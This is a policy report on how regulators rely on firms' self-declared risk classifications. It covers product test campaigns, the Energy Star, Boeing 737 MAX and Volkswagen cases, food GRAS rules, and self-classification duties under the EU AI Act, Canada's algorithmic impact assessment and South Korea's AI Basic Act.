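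In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) analyse a broader group of rules that require firms to plan how they will meet a public goal but let them choose the means. A food factory, for example, might have to identify where contamination could enter and decide how to prevent it. Regulators could instead prescribe a technology, which is difficult when factories differ, or a result, which is difficult when they cannot easily measure it. The approach relies on firms to turn their knowledge of their own operations into useful plans. Coglianese and Lazer conclude from cases in food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection that it can work, but that regulators have to intervene at several stages of production and that "good management" is ambiguous.

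The risk assessment duties in the UK's Online Safety Act resemble this approach. They help counter motivated optimism because Ofcom can act against a careless assessment without first proving what the right rating was. But a firm can produce a document that looks thorough but changes nothing.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when commitments to self-regulate lead to better compliance, using data from 1993 to 2003 on a sample of American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act. Facilities were more likely to keep their commitments when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were also more likely to do so if they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions, which a model based on money alone would not predict. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through.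 Because facilities chose whether to commit, some of these differences may reflect what kind of company volunteers. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace deterrent enforcement.

### Declaring too much

In Kaplow and Shavell's basic model, nobody falsely confesses to a harmful act, because doing so costs money and brings no benefit. Real firms, however, sometimes have reasons to declare a higher risk class than the law requires.

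A heavier fine corrects some optimistic firms, but it also pushes harmless products into the higher class when their classification is in doubt. If the fine (F) is 30 million euros and the chance of being penalised for misclassification (q) is 5%, a firm that sees a 30% chance (m) that its product belongs in the higher class expects to lose 450,000 euros by choosing the lower one. Spending 400,000 euros on the higher class is cheaper, even though the firm thinks its product probably does not belong there.

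A firm may also want to show its own staff that specifications matter. A quality control director told Braithwaite that his drug company had rejected a slightly overstrength batch for this reason, although the US drug regulator would probably not have noticed.

A firm may also overstate its risk for publicity. Choosing the stricter procedure may win cautious buyers, and warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises its power. If these benefits exceed C, the firm gains by declaring the higher class even when it is certain the lower one is correct.

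Over-declaration uses up inspections on harmless products. If 500 harmless products joined the 500 already declared high-risk in the earlier example, the same 90 inspections would cover 9% of the group instead of 18%. The authority would also have little reason to correct the excess, because customers don't complain about too much testing.

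## What do the records show about false and mistaken self-declarations?

Nobody knows what share of makers' declarations are wrong, because authorities test few products and mostly pick suspicious ones. In published tests of self-declared goods, roughly half to 70% of products failed at least one requirement, but far fewer were dangerous. The tests seldom cover whether the maker chose the right risk class, so the evidence on under-classification comes mainly from individual cases, some of which were discovered only after people had died.

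### Test campaigns

The TIC Council, a trade association of testing, inspection and certification companies, surveyed self-declared electrical goods in 2022. According to Nemko's *Product Compliance in Europe* (2023), the surveyors picked 120 products at random from shop shelves in seven EU countries, including well-known and no-name brands. All had the CE mark, and none showed signs of a third-party assessment. An independent laboratory then ran safety tests, for example on overheating and insulation. Eighty-five products (71%) failed, and 28 (23%) had dangerous faults, which could start a fire or put someone in hospital.

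The TIC Council's members sell third-party assessments, so they benefit when self-declaration looks bad. The laboratory had no ties to them, which makes its count of failures more credible. But the survey included no certified products for comparison, so it cannot show that certification would have prevented the failures. Intertek (2023), another testing company, reports a lower dangerous share, 17%, in a 2017 survey. The 2022 sample of 120 is too small to confirm a rise, because even if it was random, the true share that year could plausibly have been from about 17% to 32%.

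In 2025, authorities from 13 European countries tested 173 electronic products for lead, plasticisers and other restricted substances. They chose mostly cheap goods, such as USB fans and garden lights, with an average price of 10 euros. The European Commission's *Electronic products tested for hazardous substances* reports that 91 products (53%) failed either the laboratory tests or the checks on markings and documents. In the laboratory tests, 71% of goods from online sellers failed, compared with 36% of goods from shops. The most common fault was too much lead in the solder, which is a hazard mainly when someone recycles or dumps the product.

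In two joint campaigns on electromagnetic compatibility, national authorities tried to cover a wider range of products by choosing them almost at random across all prices and countries of origin. The EU rules limit the interference that a device may cause to radios and other equipment, and they let makers assess their own products. The EMC Administrative Co-operation Working Group's *Report on the 14th Joint Cross-Border EMC Market Surveillance Campaign (2021-22)* (2022) covers 78 USB hubs. Only 37 met every requirement the authorities checked, and 29 failed the interference tests. The hubs cost between 1.82 and 189.99 euros, and the authorities found no correlation between price and compliance.

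The earlier campaign tested 97 LED lights. The EMC Administrative Co-operation Working Group's *Report on the 12th Joint Cross-Border EMC Market Surveillance Campaign (2019-2020)* (2020) found that 39 met every requirement and 24 failed the interference tests. The share meeting every requirement was higher than in 2011, when it was only 17%. In both campaigns, the laboratories made no allowance for measurement error, so some of the failures may be marginal.

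In these two campaigns, a faulty or unavailable declaration of conformity was a good reason to test a product, but a correct one was only weak evidence that the product complied. Among the USB hubs, 84% of those with a correct declaration passed the interference tests, compared with 30% of those with a faulty declaration and 38% of those whose declaration the authorities could not obtain. Among the LED lights, however, those with faulty declarations passed slightly more often (85%) than those with correct ones (77%). Over both campaigns, 80% of products with a correct declaration passed, compared with 53% of the others.

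### Reading the failure rates

Authorities with small budgets look for bad products, so the failure rates they find are usually higher than the rate across the market. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 toaster models on sale break the rules, and complaints and past records make inspectors five times as likely to pick a bad model as a good one. About 36% of the models they pick will fail, although only 10% of all models break the rules.

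Some campaigns select products for testing in two stages. In the energy-efficiency campaign described in PROSAFE's *EEPLIANT3 Publishable Report* (2024), inspectors first chose models by risk, then sent to the laboratory a number of models that had failed a document check and seemed likely to fail the tests too. PROSAFE, a forum of European market surveillance authorities, warns that the results do not give a statistically valid picture of the market.

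JACOP, the EU programme that also ran the hazardous-substances campaign, gives a similar warning about its 2024 tests, in which 268 of 407 products (66%) failed. That failure rate is also a poor measure of self-declaration because it includes products that need outside approval before sale, such as child car seats (11 of 12 failed) and lifeboats.

Many failures concern paperwork. The UK's Office for Product Safety and Standards (2023) bought 700 popular products, such as kettles, dolls and phone chargers, half of them online and half in shops. It found that 340 failed at least one requirement, but only 81 (12% of the 700) had faults that could cause harm. The rest had labelling or marking problems that were unlikely to affect safety. For example, eight of the 50 items of children's nightwear failed, all because of missing labels or fire warnings, but the fabric passed the flammability tests.

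In the 2024 campaign, JACOP counted 15 of 17 electric motors as non-compliant because they lacked required product information, although all 17 met the efficiency requirements.

Paperwork failures still matter for enforcement. Authorities checked 64 USB hubs for the manufacturer's name and address, and 12 did not carry the correct information. If such a hub turns out to be faulty, inspectors may not know whom to order to fix it.

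Test campaigns can also miss faults, because full testing is expensive. The Office for Product Safety and Standards tested seven of its 15 product types against only part of the relevant rules, so some products it counted as compliant might have failed the tests it left out. It also chose best-selling products to test, and it warns against using its results to estimate compliance nationwide.

| Products | How the testers chose them | Failed any requirement checked | Failed technical tests | Could cause harm |
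|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declared electrical goods, 2022 | At random from shop shelves | 85 of 120 (71%), safety rules only | Not separated from warnings | 28 (23%) |
| Cheap electronics, 2025 | By type and low price | 91 of 173 (53%) | 86 (50%) | Not reported |
| USB hubs, 2021–22 | Nearly at random | 41 of 78 (53%) | 29 (37%) | Not reported |
| LED lights, 2019–20 | Nearly at random | 58 of 97 (60%) | 24 (25%) | Not reported |
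| Popular UK consumer goods, 2021–22 | Best-sellers in 14 categories | 340 of 700 (49%) | Not reported | 81 (12%) |

### Energy Star and the petrol-powered alarm clock

Investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tested the Energy Star scheme by making false declarations. Energy Star is a voluntary government label for energy-efficient products. A maker that declared its product efficient gained benefits instead of avoiding duties, because buyers could get tax credits and rebates, and federal agencies had to buy labelled goods in certain categories.

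The investigators set up four fake companies with websites and applied for the Energy Star label for 20 products that did not exist, according to Good Morning America's *Government investigation faults Energy Star rating*. The programme certified 15, rejected two and did not respond about the other three, according to GAO's *Energy Star Program*. One certified product was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. Officials approved it without looking at the company's website or questioning the clock's claimed efficiency. Another was an "air purifier" made from a space heater with a feather duster on top.

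According to LightNOW's *Ouch Energy Star Proves Vulnerable to Easy Fraud* (2010), only four of the 20 products needed verification by an independent third party. The programme required one product to meet an ozone safety standard, but the investigators got past this control by certifying compliance themselves. Two of the fake companies received purchase requests from real businesses that had found them on Energy Star's list of partners.

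The experiment shows how easily a dishonest company could get the label, but not how many did. Officials replied that tests of products on sale and industry self-policing kept standards up. GAO did not examine those controls, and tests of products on sale could not catch products that were never sold. But some real products, including refrigerators from LG and Kenmore, had also carried the label wrongly.

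Wendt describes in *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement* how the programme then overhauled its standards and certification. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began reviewing laboratory reports before allowing a product to carry the label. Since 2011, each product has needed testing by an accredited laboratory and certification by an outside body. The certification bodies also retest some products already on sale.

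### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor reading caused software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. Boeing had added MCAS because the plane's larger engines changed how it handled in some manoeuvres.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an aircraft design before airlines can use it, but it delegates part of this work to manufacturers. Under the Organization Designation Authorization programme, Boeing employees perform some of the checks on the FAA's behalf. For each system, the manufacturer rates how bad the effects of a failure could be, from "minor" through "major" and "hazardous" to "catastrophic". If a failure could be catastrophic, the manufacturer must show that it is extremely improbable and that no single fault can cause it.

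Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". It assumed pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. With this rating, Boeing did not have to show that the aircraft could withstand any single fault in the system. It let MCAS act on data from only one of the two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure how steeply the wing meets the air.

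Staff for the Democratic majority on the House Transportation Committee investigated the 737 Max crashes. Good Morning America's *House faults Boeing FAA 737 Max investigation* quotes their conclusion that Boeing had "failed to appropriately classify MCAS as a safety-critical system". They also found that this failure had kept critical information from pilots, who did not know MCAS existed.

Some of this looks like the motivated optimism described earlier. The assumption about pilots was convenient and had a long history in aircraft design, but Boeing had evidence against it. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and described the result as catastrophic. The committee accused Boeing of withholding crucial information from the FAA, and lawmakers suggested that the company had wanted to cut costs and get the plane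 to market quickly, according to Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020). In a January 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury later acquitted the only one prosecutors charged.

The FAA did not discover the wrong rating before the first crash. Afterwards it issued instructions to pilots, but it grounded the plane only after the second crash. On paper, the plane met the requirements that went with Boeing's rating. Good Morning America's *House committee final report Boeing FAA failures blame* quotes committee chairman Peter DeFazio as saying the problem was that "it was compliant and not safe, and people died". WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* adds that the investigators blamed Boeing's misjudgements and numerous lapses in the FAA's oversight.

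Before the plane could return to service, the FAA required MCAS to use data from both sensors. In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without a command from the pilots. Before the FAA delegates the review of a critical design feature, it must also check the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will behave. The Act lets the FAA keep delegating certification work, so Boeing's employees still do much of it.

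### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen knew that its declarations were false. In the United States, carmakers run most emissions tests themselves, and the EPA certifies cars largely on the basis of those results. Carmakers must also disclose any software that makes the emission controls less effective. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected the standard laboratory test from signs such as steering-wheel movement. The software ran the emission controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

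Volkswagen applied under the correct risk class but falsely claimed to meet that class's requirements. If it had applied honestly, it would have had to either fit controls that worked in everyday driving or keep the cars off the American market. Such controls would have cost more and perhaps made the cars less convenient to own.

The exposure began with researchers who were not looking for fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, wanted to know how clean diesel cars were in normal use, so it hired a team from West Virginia University. In 2013 the team fitted three cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them on American roads. The two Volkswagens greatly exceeded the limit for nitrogen oxides, one of them by a factor of 15 to 35, while the third car, a BMW, generally met it. Both Volkswagens passed when tested in the laboratory of California's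 air regulator.

The team published its results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and in December it offered to fix the cars with a software update. California's regulator tested updated cars and found their emissions were still too high. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators had threatened to withhold approval of its 2016 diesel models. It had installed the deceptive software in about 11 million cars worldwide, and the affair eventually cost it more than 30 billion euros.

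In Europe, where officials approve car types before sale, outside testers attended the laboratory tests, and the software deceived them too. More testers would not have helped as long as they ran the same predictable test. European Accreditation, the association of Europe's national accreditation bodies, points out that the European Commission had identified a need to tackle non-compliant vehicles before the scandal broke. The Commission's own researchers had reported in 2011 that diesel cars had high emissions on the road.

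The EU has since made road tests part of type approval, starting with new models in September 2017. It also introduced the minimum number of checks, described earlier, on cars already on the market. The EPA told carmakers in September 2015 that it would add tests under ordinary driving conditions. Carmakers cannot know exactly what these tests will involve, so writing software that recognises them is much harder.

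### Food ingredients that companies declare safe

American food companies can decide for themselves whether a new ingredient needs government approval. Since 1958, the law has required the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve food additives before sale. But an ingredient does not count as a food additive if it is "generally recognised as safe" (GRAS) by qualified experts for its intended use. A company may reach this conclusion itself, often with help from experts it hires, and does not have to tell the FDA.

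When a company declares an ingredient safe, it is judging that the ingredient falls outside the approval procedure, and if it is wrong, the ingredient skips that procedure entirely. Nobody can calculate an error rate, because there is no complete list of the ingredients that companies have declared safe.

Mistaken self-declarations tend to be discovered when people get ill. In 2022, hundreds of customers of the food company Daily Harvest reported illness, some with liver damage, after eating a frozen lentil product. The company blamed tara flour, an ingredient made from the seeds of a South American tree. The FDA never confirmed the cause, but in 2024 it concluded that tara flour did not meet the "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS) standard and was therefore an unapproved food additive.

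Alcoholic drinks with added caffeine came to the FDA's attention in a similar way. They had been on sale for years before state officials raised concerns about young people hospitalized after drinking them. In November 2010, the FDA warned four manufacturers that caffeine was an unsafe additive in these drinks, and the companies removed it or stopped selling the products.

On 11 August 2026, the FDA proposed a rule that would make companies report their conclusions that ingredients are safe. The White House's budget office had been reviewing the plan since December 2025, according to JD Supra's *A New Recipe for GRAS?*, and members of Congress have introduced their own reform bills. Morrison Foerster's *FDA Publishes Proposed Rule to Mandate GRAS Notification* (2026) explains that the rule would cover human and animal food and that the FDA is accepting comments until 9 December 2026. Companies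 would have to tell the FDA why they consider an ingredient safe, unless one of seven exceptions applies. One exception covers uses for which the FDA has said, in reply to an earlier notice, that it has no questions.

The proposal would not require approval. A company could keep selling an ingredient while the FDA reviewed its notice, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations?* (2026). Companies could report ingredients already on the market through a simpler procedure, without initially submitting the safety data. A company that failed to notify the FDA would not automatically have to stop selling, but, according to Kelley Drye's *FDA’s Proposed GRAS Rule*, its products could face closer scrutiny.

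The rule would do little to make a company's judgement more accurate, but it would give the FDA a list of the ingredients that companies have declared safe. The FDA may struggle to review all of these ingredients, since it long argued that compulsory notices would take too many resources.

If the FDA adopts the rule as proposed, it will take effect 60 days after publication and companies will have another 18 months to comply, according to Manatt's *FDA Closing the GRAS Loophole?* (2026). Courts may block the rule before then. Some commentators argue that the FDA lacks the legal power to demand notices, as Gibson Dunn's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification for Food Substances* (2026) notes, and Arnall Golden Gregory's *Self-GRAS No More?* (2026) predicts a significant legal challenge.

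### How the failures come to light

False claims of conformity are the easiest to find. Anyone can check whether a USB hub meets the interference limits by buying one and paying a laboratory to test it, and a university team with portable equipment exposed Volkswagen's false emissions claims. This is why nearly all the available failure rates concern conformity.

It is harder to detect when a developer has put a product in too low a class, because the product can pass every test that class requires. To find Boeing's mistake before the crashes, the FAA would have had to read the safety analysis and challenge its assumption about how pilots would react. None of the test campaigns reports how often products were put in the wrong class, and Ofcom's requests to reconsider risk ratings cover only the ratings it chose to challenge.

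Regulators know least about products they never see, such as food ingredients that companies declare safe without telling anyone and most small parcels ordered from abroad. In 2024, 4.6 billion items entered the EU, and authorities inspected only 82 in every million, according to a speaker in the European Forum for Manufacturing's *Promoting Competitiveness by Reinforcing EU Market Surveillance System* (2025). That is fewer than 400,000 items. Many of the uninspected items may be safe.

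Self-declaration can also work well. EU manufacturers declare the energy performance of household refrigerators themselves, and 17 of the 18 that JACOP tested in 2024 met the requirements. The other result was inconclusive because the authorities could not complete the repeat tests. The sample was small, but the authorities generally choose products by risk, which should make the results worse than those for the whole market. In Australia and New Zealand, all ten refrigerators in the Standing Committee of Officials' *Check Testing Report 2022-2023* (2026) passed a set of electrical safety tests, while all ten pool chlorinators in the same programme failed. The refrigerator result there is weaker evidence for self-declaration because equipment in this risk class also needs a certificate before sale.

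Self-declaration alone does not explain the refrigerators' good record, because makers of solid-fuel boilers also declare their own products' compliance with the EU's energy and emissions rules, and nine of the ten boilers in the 2024 campaign failed. One plausible reason for the difference is that large companies with well-known brands make most refrigerators, and that consumer magazines and competitors regularly test them.

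## Which AI laws let providers classify their own systems?

In the EU, Canada and South Korea, the organisation that sells or uses an AI system makes the first judgement about the system's risk class. An EU provider that exempts its system from the high-risk class must enter it in a public register. A Canadian government department answers a questionnaire, and a formula turns its answers into a risk level. A South Korean company classifies its own system but can ask a ministry to confirm the result.

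The EU's AI Act has two routes into the high-risk class. One covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices. The other covers uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, policing, migration, and justice and elections.

### A CV-sorting tool under the AI Act

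Suppose a company sells software that sorts applications for warehouse jobs into two folders, depending on whether it finds a forklift licence. Busy recruiters open only the folder of applications where it found one.

The company must first decide whether its software is an AI system. The Act's definition covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. Software that uses a language model to find a licence in free text fits this definition, but an online form with a tick box for the licence probably does not.

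Next, the company checks the list. Annex III includes AI intended to analyse and filter job applications, so the tool is on it.

A listed system is high-risk unless it poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it does not materially influence decisions. Article 6(3) sets out four conditions for this exemption, and a system needs to meet only one. The recruitment examples in the table illustrate these conditions.

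| Condition | Task that might qualify | Similar task that probably would not |
|---|---|---|
| The system performs a narrow procedural task | Spotting duplicate applications | Scoring how well each applicant fits the job |
| It improves the result of a completed human activity | Polishing a rejection letter that a recruiter has written | Reordering a recruiter's shortlist |
| It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper review | Pointing out that a department has begun rejecting more applicants from one district | Reversing those rejections automatically |
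| It performs a preparatory task for an assessment | Translating CVs into the recruiter's language | Adding a verdict on each applicant to the translation |

The company would probably rely on the first condition, since looking for one licence sounds like a narrow procedural task. But if the software overlooks a licence, the recruiter never sees the application. An authority could reasonably conclude that the tool materially influences who gets the job.

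A listed system that profiles people cannot use the exemption. The Act uses the definition of profiling in EU data protection law, which covers automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work. A tool that ranks applicants by expected performance clearly does this, so it is always high-risk. The forklift tool is a less clear case. The company can argue that the tool looks up a fact without evaluating anyone, while a critic can reply that it evaluates who is qualified. Even software that looks for unusual patterns in hiring decisions may profile the recruiter who made them.

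The Act required the Commission to issue guidelines on such cases by 2 February 2026, but the Commission missed the deadline. Shortly before that date, a senior Commission official, Renate Nikolay, signalled a delay, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). The Commission published drafts on 19 May and planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026).

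If the company claims the exemption, it must document its reasoning and register the tool before selling it. Accepting the high-risk class brings many more duties, including testing the tool before sale against metrics and thresholds set in advance and using sufficiently representative data, according to the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces. A sensible test for this tool would measure how often the software misses a genuine licence, including foreign ones. A company that claims the exemption does not have to run that test, even though the results might show that the exemption was a mistake.

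### When an authority disagrees

Article 80 of the EU AI Act lets a national market surveillance authority overrule a company's decision that its system is not high-risk. The authority must evaluate the classification if it has sufficient reason to think the system is high-risk. A rejected applicant's complaint or an odd entry in the register might prompt the evaluation. If the authority finds that the system is high-risk, it orders the company to comply with the high-risk rules by a deadline. If the company does not comply, the authority can restrict the system or take it off the market.

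The Article provides for fines when a provider misses the deadline or misclassified its system to avoid the rules. To fine a provider for misclassification, the authority has to prove that it meant to avoid the rules. This will be difficult when a condition is as vague as "narrow procedural task", because the provider can say that it read the rule differently. The Act's general penalty rules may still apply to the duties that the provider neglected in the meantime. But a provider that made an honest mistake and corrects it promptly may lose little more than the cost of complying late.

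For large companies, the maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules is 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower. According to *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by the European digital rights network EDRi and several allies, the 2026 amendment extended the lower maximum to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 employees and an annual turnover below 150 million euros.

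If the forklift company has a turnover of 10 million euros, its fine cannot exceed 300,000 euros. Suppose that accepting the high-risk class would cost it 400,000 euros, as in the earlier example. The fine alone would then not deter the company, even if it were certain to be caught. If caught, though, it would also spend the 400,000 euros on complying late, for a total loss of 700,000 euros. If it considered only money, it would declare truthfully only if it thought the chance of being caught was at least 57%.

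The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, sometimes takes the national authority's place. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Office alone supervises a developer that sells, for example, a CV tool built on its own general-purpose model. The Office can enter business premises in the EU, examine records and question staff. A national authority that suspects such a developer of breaking the rules can ask the Office to act, and the Office must say within four months whether it will.

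### The dispute over the register

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed that providers no longer have to register systems they had exempted. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) called registration a "disproportionate compliance burden" for systems that pose no significant risk. Providers would still have had to document their reasoning and show it to authorities on request.

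A European Commission staff paper estimated the savings from abolishing the duty to register. It started with 222,750 EU companies that use AI and assumed that a third of them also develop it, that 10% of those provide systems for high-risk uses, and that at most 20% of these could claim the exemption. That left 1,485 companies. Each would need about two and a half hours to register, at 40 euros an hour, so they would save 100 euros each, or 148,500 euros a year in total. The Commission expected its whole package of AI Act changes to save between 297.2 and 433.2 million euros, so abolishing the duty accounted for at most 0.05% of the savings.

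The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) criticised the package's savings estimates in general as overly simplistic and one-sided. In this case, even the Commission's own figures give little support for abolition, and they suggest that the register would be short enough to be useful. If 1,485 companies registered one system each, the 27 member states would average 55 entries each, few enough for an authority to read them all.

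The Commission also cited the systems' low risk, but the evidence for that is the provider's own classification, which the register exists partly to let others question. EDRi and its allies objected that without the register, authorities might not know which providers had exempted themselves, which would make the power to request those providers' documents far less meaningful. *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, also recommended keeping the registration duties.

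Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to keep the duty but require less information. The forklift company's entry will still give its name, the product's name and purpose, and which of the four conditions it relies on. The final law removed the list of member states where the system is on sale and the short summary of the grounds for the exemption, so readers won't learn from the entry why the company thinks its tool performs a narrow procedural task.

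Authorities can still ask for the full reasoning. The change mainly affects people who cannot ask for it, such as rejected applicants, journalists and researchers. It may also slow down an authority that wants to know which registered systems are on sale in its country.

### AI inside regulated products

The Act applies two tests to AI in a product with its own safety law. The AI must be a safety component of the product or the product itself, and the product must require third-party assessment before sale.

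The European Parliament and Council thought the original definition of "safety component" was unclear and could make too many systems high-risk. The revised definition covers AI that the provider intends for safety. It also covers AI whose failure would endanger health and safety, whatever the provider's purpose.

AI that keeps a lift's doors from closing on a passenger is a safety component, while AI that decides which lift answers a call normally is not, because its purpose is efficiency. AI that adjusts the brakes is a safety component if a malfunction could injure passengers, even if the manufacturer describes it as an energy-saving feature.

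EDRi and its allies worry that when a system affects workers, providers will present it as a tool for optimisation or efficiency. The failure test answers part of this objection, because authorities do not need the manufacturer's description to examine what happens when a component breaks. But the test does not cover harm from a system that works as intended, such as software that sets the pace of a production line and could exhaust workers.

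The amendment also moved machinery to a different part of the Act, so most of the Act's requirements no longer apply directly to AI in industrial machines. Machinery law is to include corresponding requirements instead. The groups call this a dangerous carve-out because machinery law was not designed to address problems such as bias or worker monitoring.

The third-party assessment test can also exempt AI that matters for safety. Suppose the Wi-Fi toaster described earlier has AI that switches off the heat before the bread catches fire. If the toaster needs a notified body only because it uses radio spectrum, the amended Act does not treat the AI as high-risk.

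One mistaken self-assessment can remove two sets of duties. If a company wrongly puts a diagnostic app in class I, the medical device class that generally needs no outside assessment by a notified body, it avoids both that assessment and the AI Act's high-risk requirements for products.

### Who checks a high-risk system

Even if the forklift company accepts that its tool is high-risk, no outside body has to examine the tool before sale. For every listed area except biometrics, the Act prescribes "internal control". This resembles the procedure for a toaster, except that the company also checks its own quality management system and registers the tool as high-risk.

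Under-classifying a CV tool is less damaging in one respect than under-classifying a medical device, because the tool would not have needed an outside examination anyway. But the company still avoids the duties to manage risks, test the tool, check its data and design it for human oversight, and employers that use the tool avoid duties of their own.

For biometric systems, such as those that identify people at a distance or infer their emotions, the provider may choose internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or "common specifications", the Commission's substitute rules. Otherwise, a notified body must assess the system. With standards in short supply, a provider of biometric systems may therefore have to pay for an outside assessment, while the forklift company can still assess itself.

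The Commission can extend compulsory outside assessment to other listed uses without a new law, though Parliament or the member states could object.

AI in regulated products follows the assessment procedure in the relevant product law, and that procedure must also cover the AI Act's requirements. Having high-risk AI in a product does not by itself make a notified body compulsory. If the product law lets a manufacturer avoid one by applying harmonised standards, the manufacturer keeps this option under the Future of Life Institute text, provided it also applies standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

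### When the duties start

The duties for listed uses, including the registration of exempted systems, begin on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. The duties for AI in regulated products begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The Commission had proposed to start the duties once standards and other support were available, with a final deadline in case these took too long. The law instead sets fixed dates, which will apply even if the standards are not ready.

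As a result, there is no record yet of how often providers claim the exemption or how often authorities overrule them.

The delay also gives companies a reason to sell early. If the forklift tool is on the market before December 2027, it will face the high-risk duties only after a significant change to its design. The company will be the first to judge whether a change is significant. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

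### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019, covers software that federal departments use to make administrative decisions or to help officials make them, for example by sorting visa applications. Before using such software, a department must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment.

Some questions measure risk. They ask, for instance, how long the effects of a decision last, whether anyone can reverse them and whether the people affected are particularly vulnerable. Each answer earns points, and the total, as a percentage of the maximum, gives the raw risk score. Other questions award points for precautions, such as consulting experts and checking data for bias. If *r* is the raw risk score and *m* is the share of precaution points that the department earns, its final score *s* is

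s = r if m is below 80%, and
s = 0.85r if m is 80% or more.

The final score puts the system in one of four levels, with boundaries at 25%, 50% and 75%. For example, a visa-sorting system with a raw score of 56% would be in level III, where a human must make the final decision. If the department earns 80% of the precaution points, the score falls to 47.6% and the system moves to level II, where it may decide without direct human involvement.

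The formula is harder to interpret in one's own favour than the AI Act's four conditions, because a department cannot simply declare its system low-risk. But the department still chooses the answers, and it may be unclear whether, for example, a refused visa counts as reversible. When a score is near the boundary between two levels, one or two answers can change the level. The fixed deduction is also accurate only if precautions reduce every kind of risk by the same proportion, which is unlikely.

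Departments must publish their completed assessments, so outsiders can see how they arrived at their scores. This gives the public more detail than the EU register will. But the two schemes regulate different organisations. A Canadian department assesses its own use of a system, often one it has bought, and has no product to sell. It may still want a low level, because automating decisions saves staff time. The Directive is government policy, and departments that ignore it face internal consequences instead of fines.

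### South Korea's high-impact AI

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, regulates "high-impact" AI. The term covers systems that may significantly affect or endanger people's lives, physical safety or basic rights in listed areas, including energy, drinking water, health care, transport, hiring and loans. As in the EU, a company has to judge both whether its system is used in a listed area and whether the effect is large enough to qualify.

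In South Korea, a company must review whether its AI system is high-impact before offering the product. If it is unsure, it can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT, which may consult outside experts. Companies with high-impact systems must manage risks, explain the system's results as far as technically possible, protect users and arrange human supervision.

If the forklift company did not know whether sorting applications counts as a hiring judgement, it would benefit from asking the ministry, because an official answer would settle the question before customers depend on the product. The AI Act offers guidelines and supervised test environments, but no similar right to have a ministry confirm a system's classification.

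But the companies most likely to misclassify their systems have little reason to ask the ministry. Some have already settled on the reading that suits them, and those evading the rules won't invite scrutiny. The ministry can investigate and order corrections, but the maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, or roughly 20,000 US dollars, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Companies that comply will therefore do so mostly for other reasons, such as their reputation or their relations with the ministry.

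### How common self-assessment is

The best available count of rules on testing AI comes from an August 2026 study of the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions by Schwab and colleagues. They collected 136 provisions on evaluating general-purpose AI or verifying claims about it. Ninety of these provide for self-assessment, and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party. Some provisions allow either and are counted in both groups, so at least 60 provide for self-assessment with no independent alternative.

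A provision in this study is usually one section of a document, and was included only if it directed an identified organisation to measure or check something specific. The documents include laws, guidance, national strategies and bills that have not passed, and only six of the 136 provisions are in binding law. Long documents also have more influence on the figures because they can contain more provisions. Thirteen of Australia's 25 provisions, for example, come from the state of New South Wales. The figures therefore do not mean that two-thirds of countries or AI laws rely on self-assessment.

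The study also did not count how many laws let providers choose their own risk class. Its 90 provisions concern who carries out an evaluation, and many apply to organisations that use AI rather than build it. Across all 136 provisions, 43 place a duty on users and 40 on providers.

The provisions that do require independent checks are often based on older forms of regulation. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates expects financial institutions to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year, much as a bank would check any other supplier. In Dubai's international financial district, the data protection commissioner uses existing powers to accredit the bodies that certify AI systems.

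## Can computing power, revenue or user numbers serve as a firmer trigger?

Several laws use the number of calculations used to train a model, a company's revenue in the previous year or the number of people who use its website as stand-ins for risk. They do so because a company has less room to dispute these numbers than to dispute whether its software performs a "narrow procedural task".

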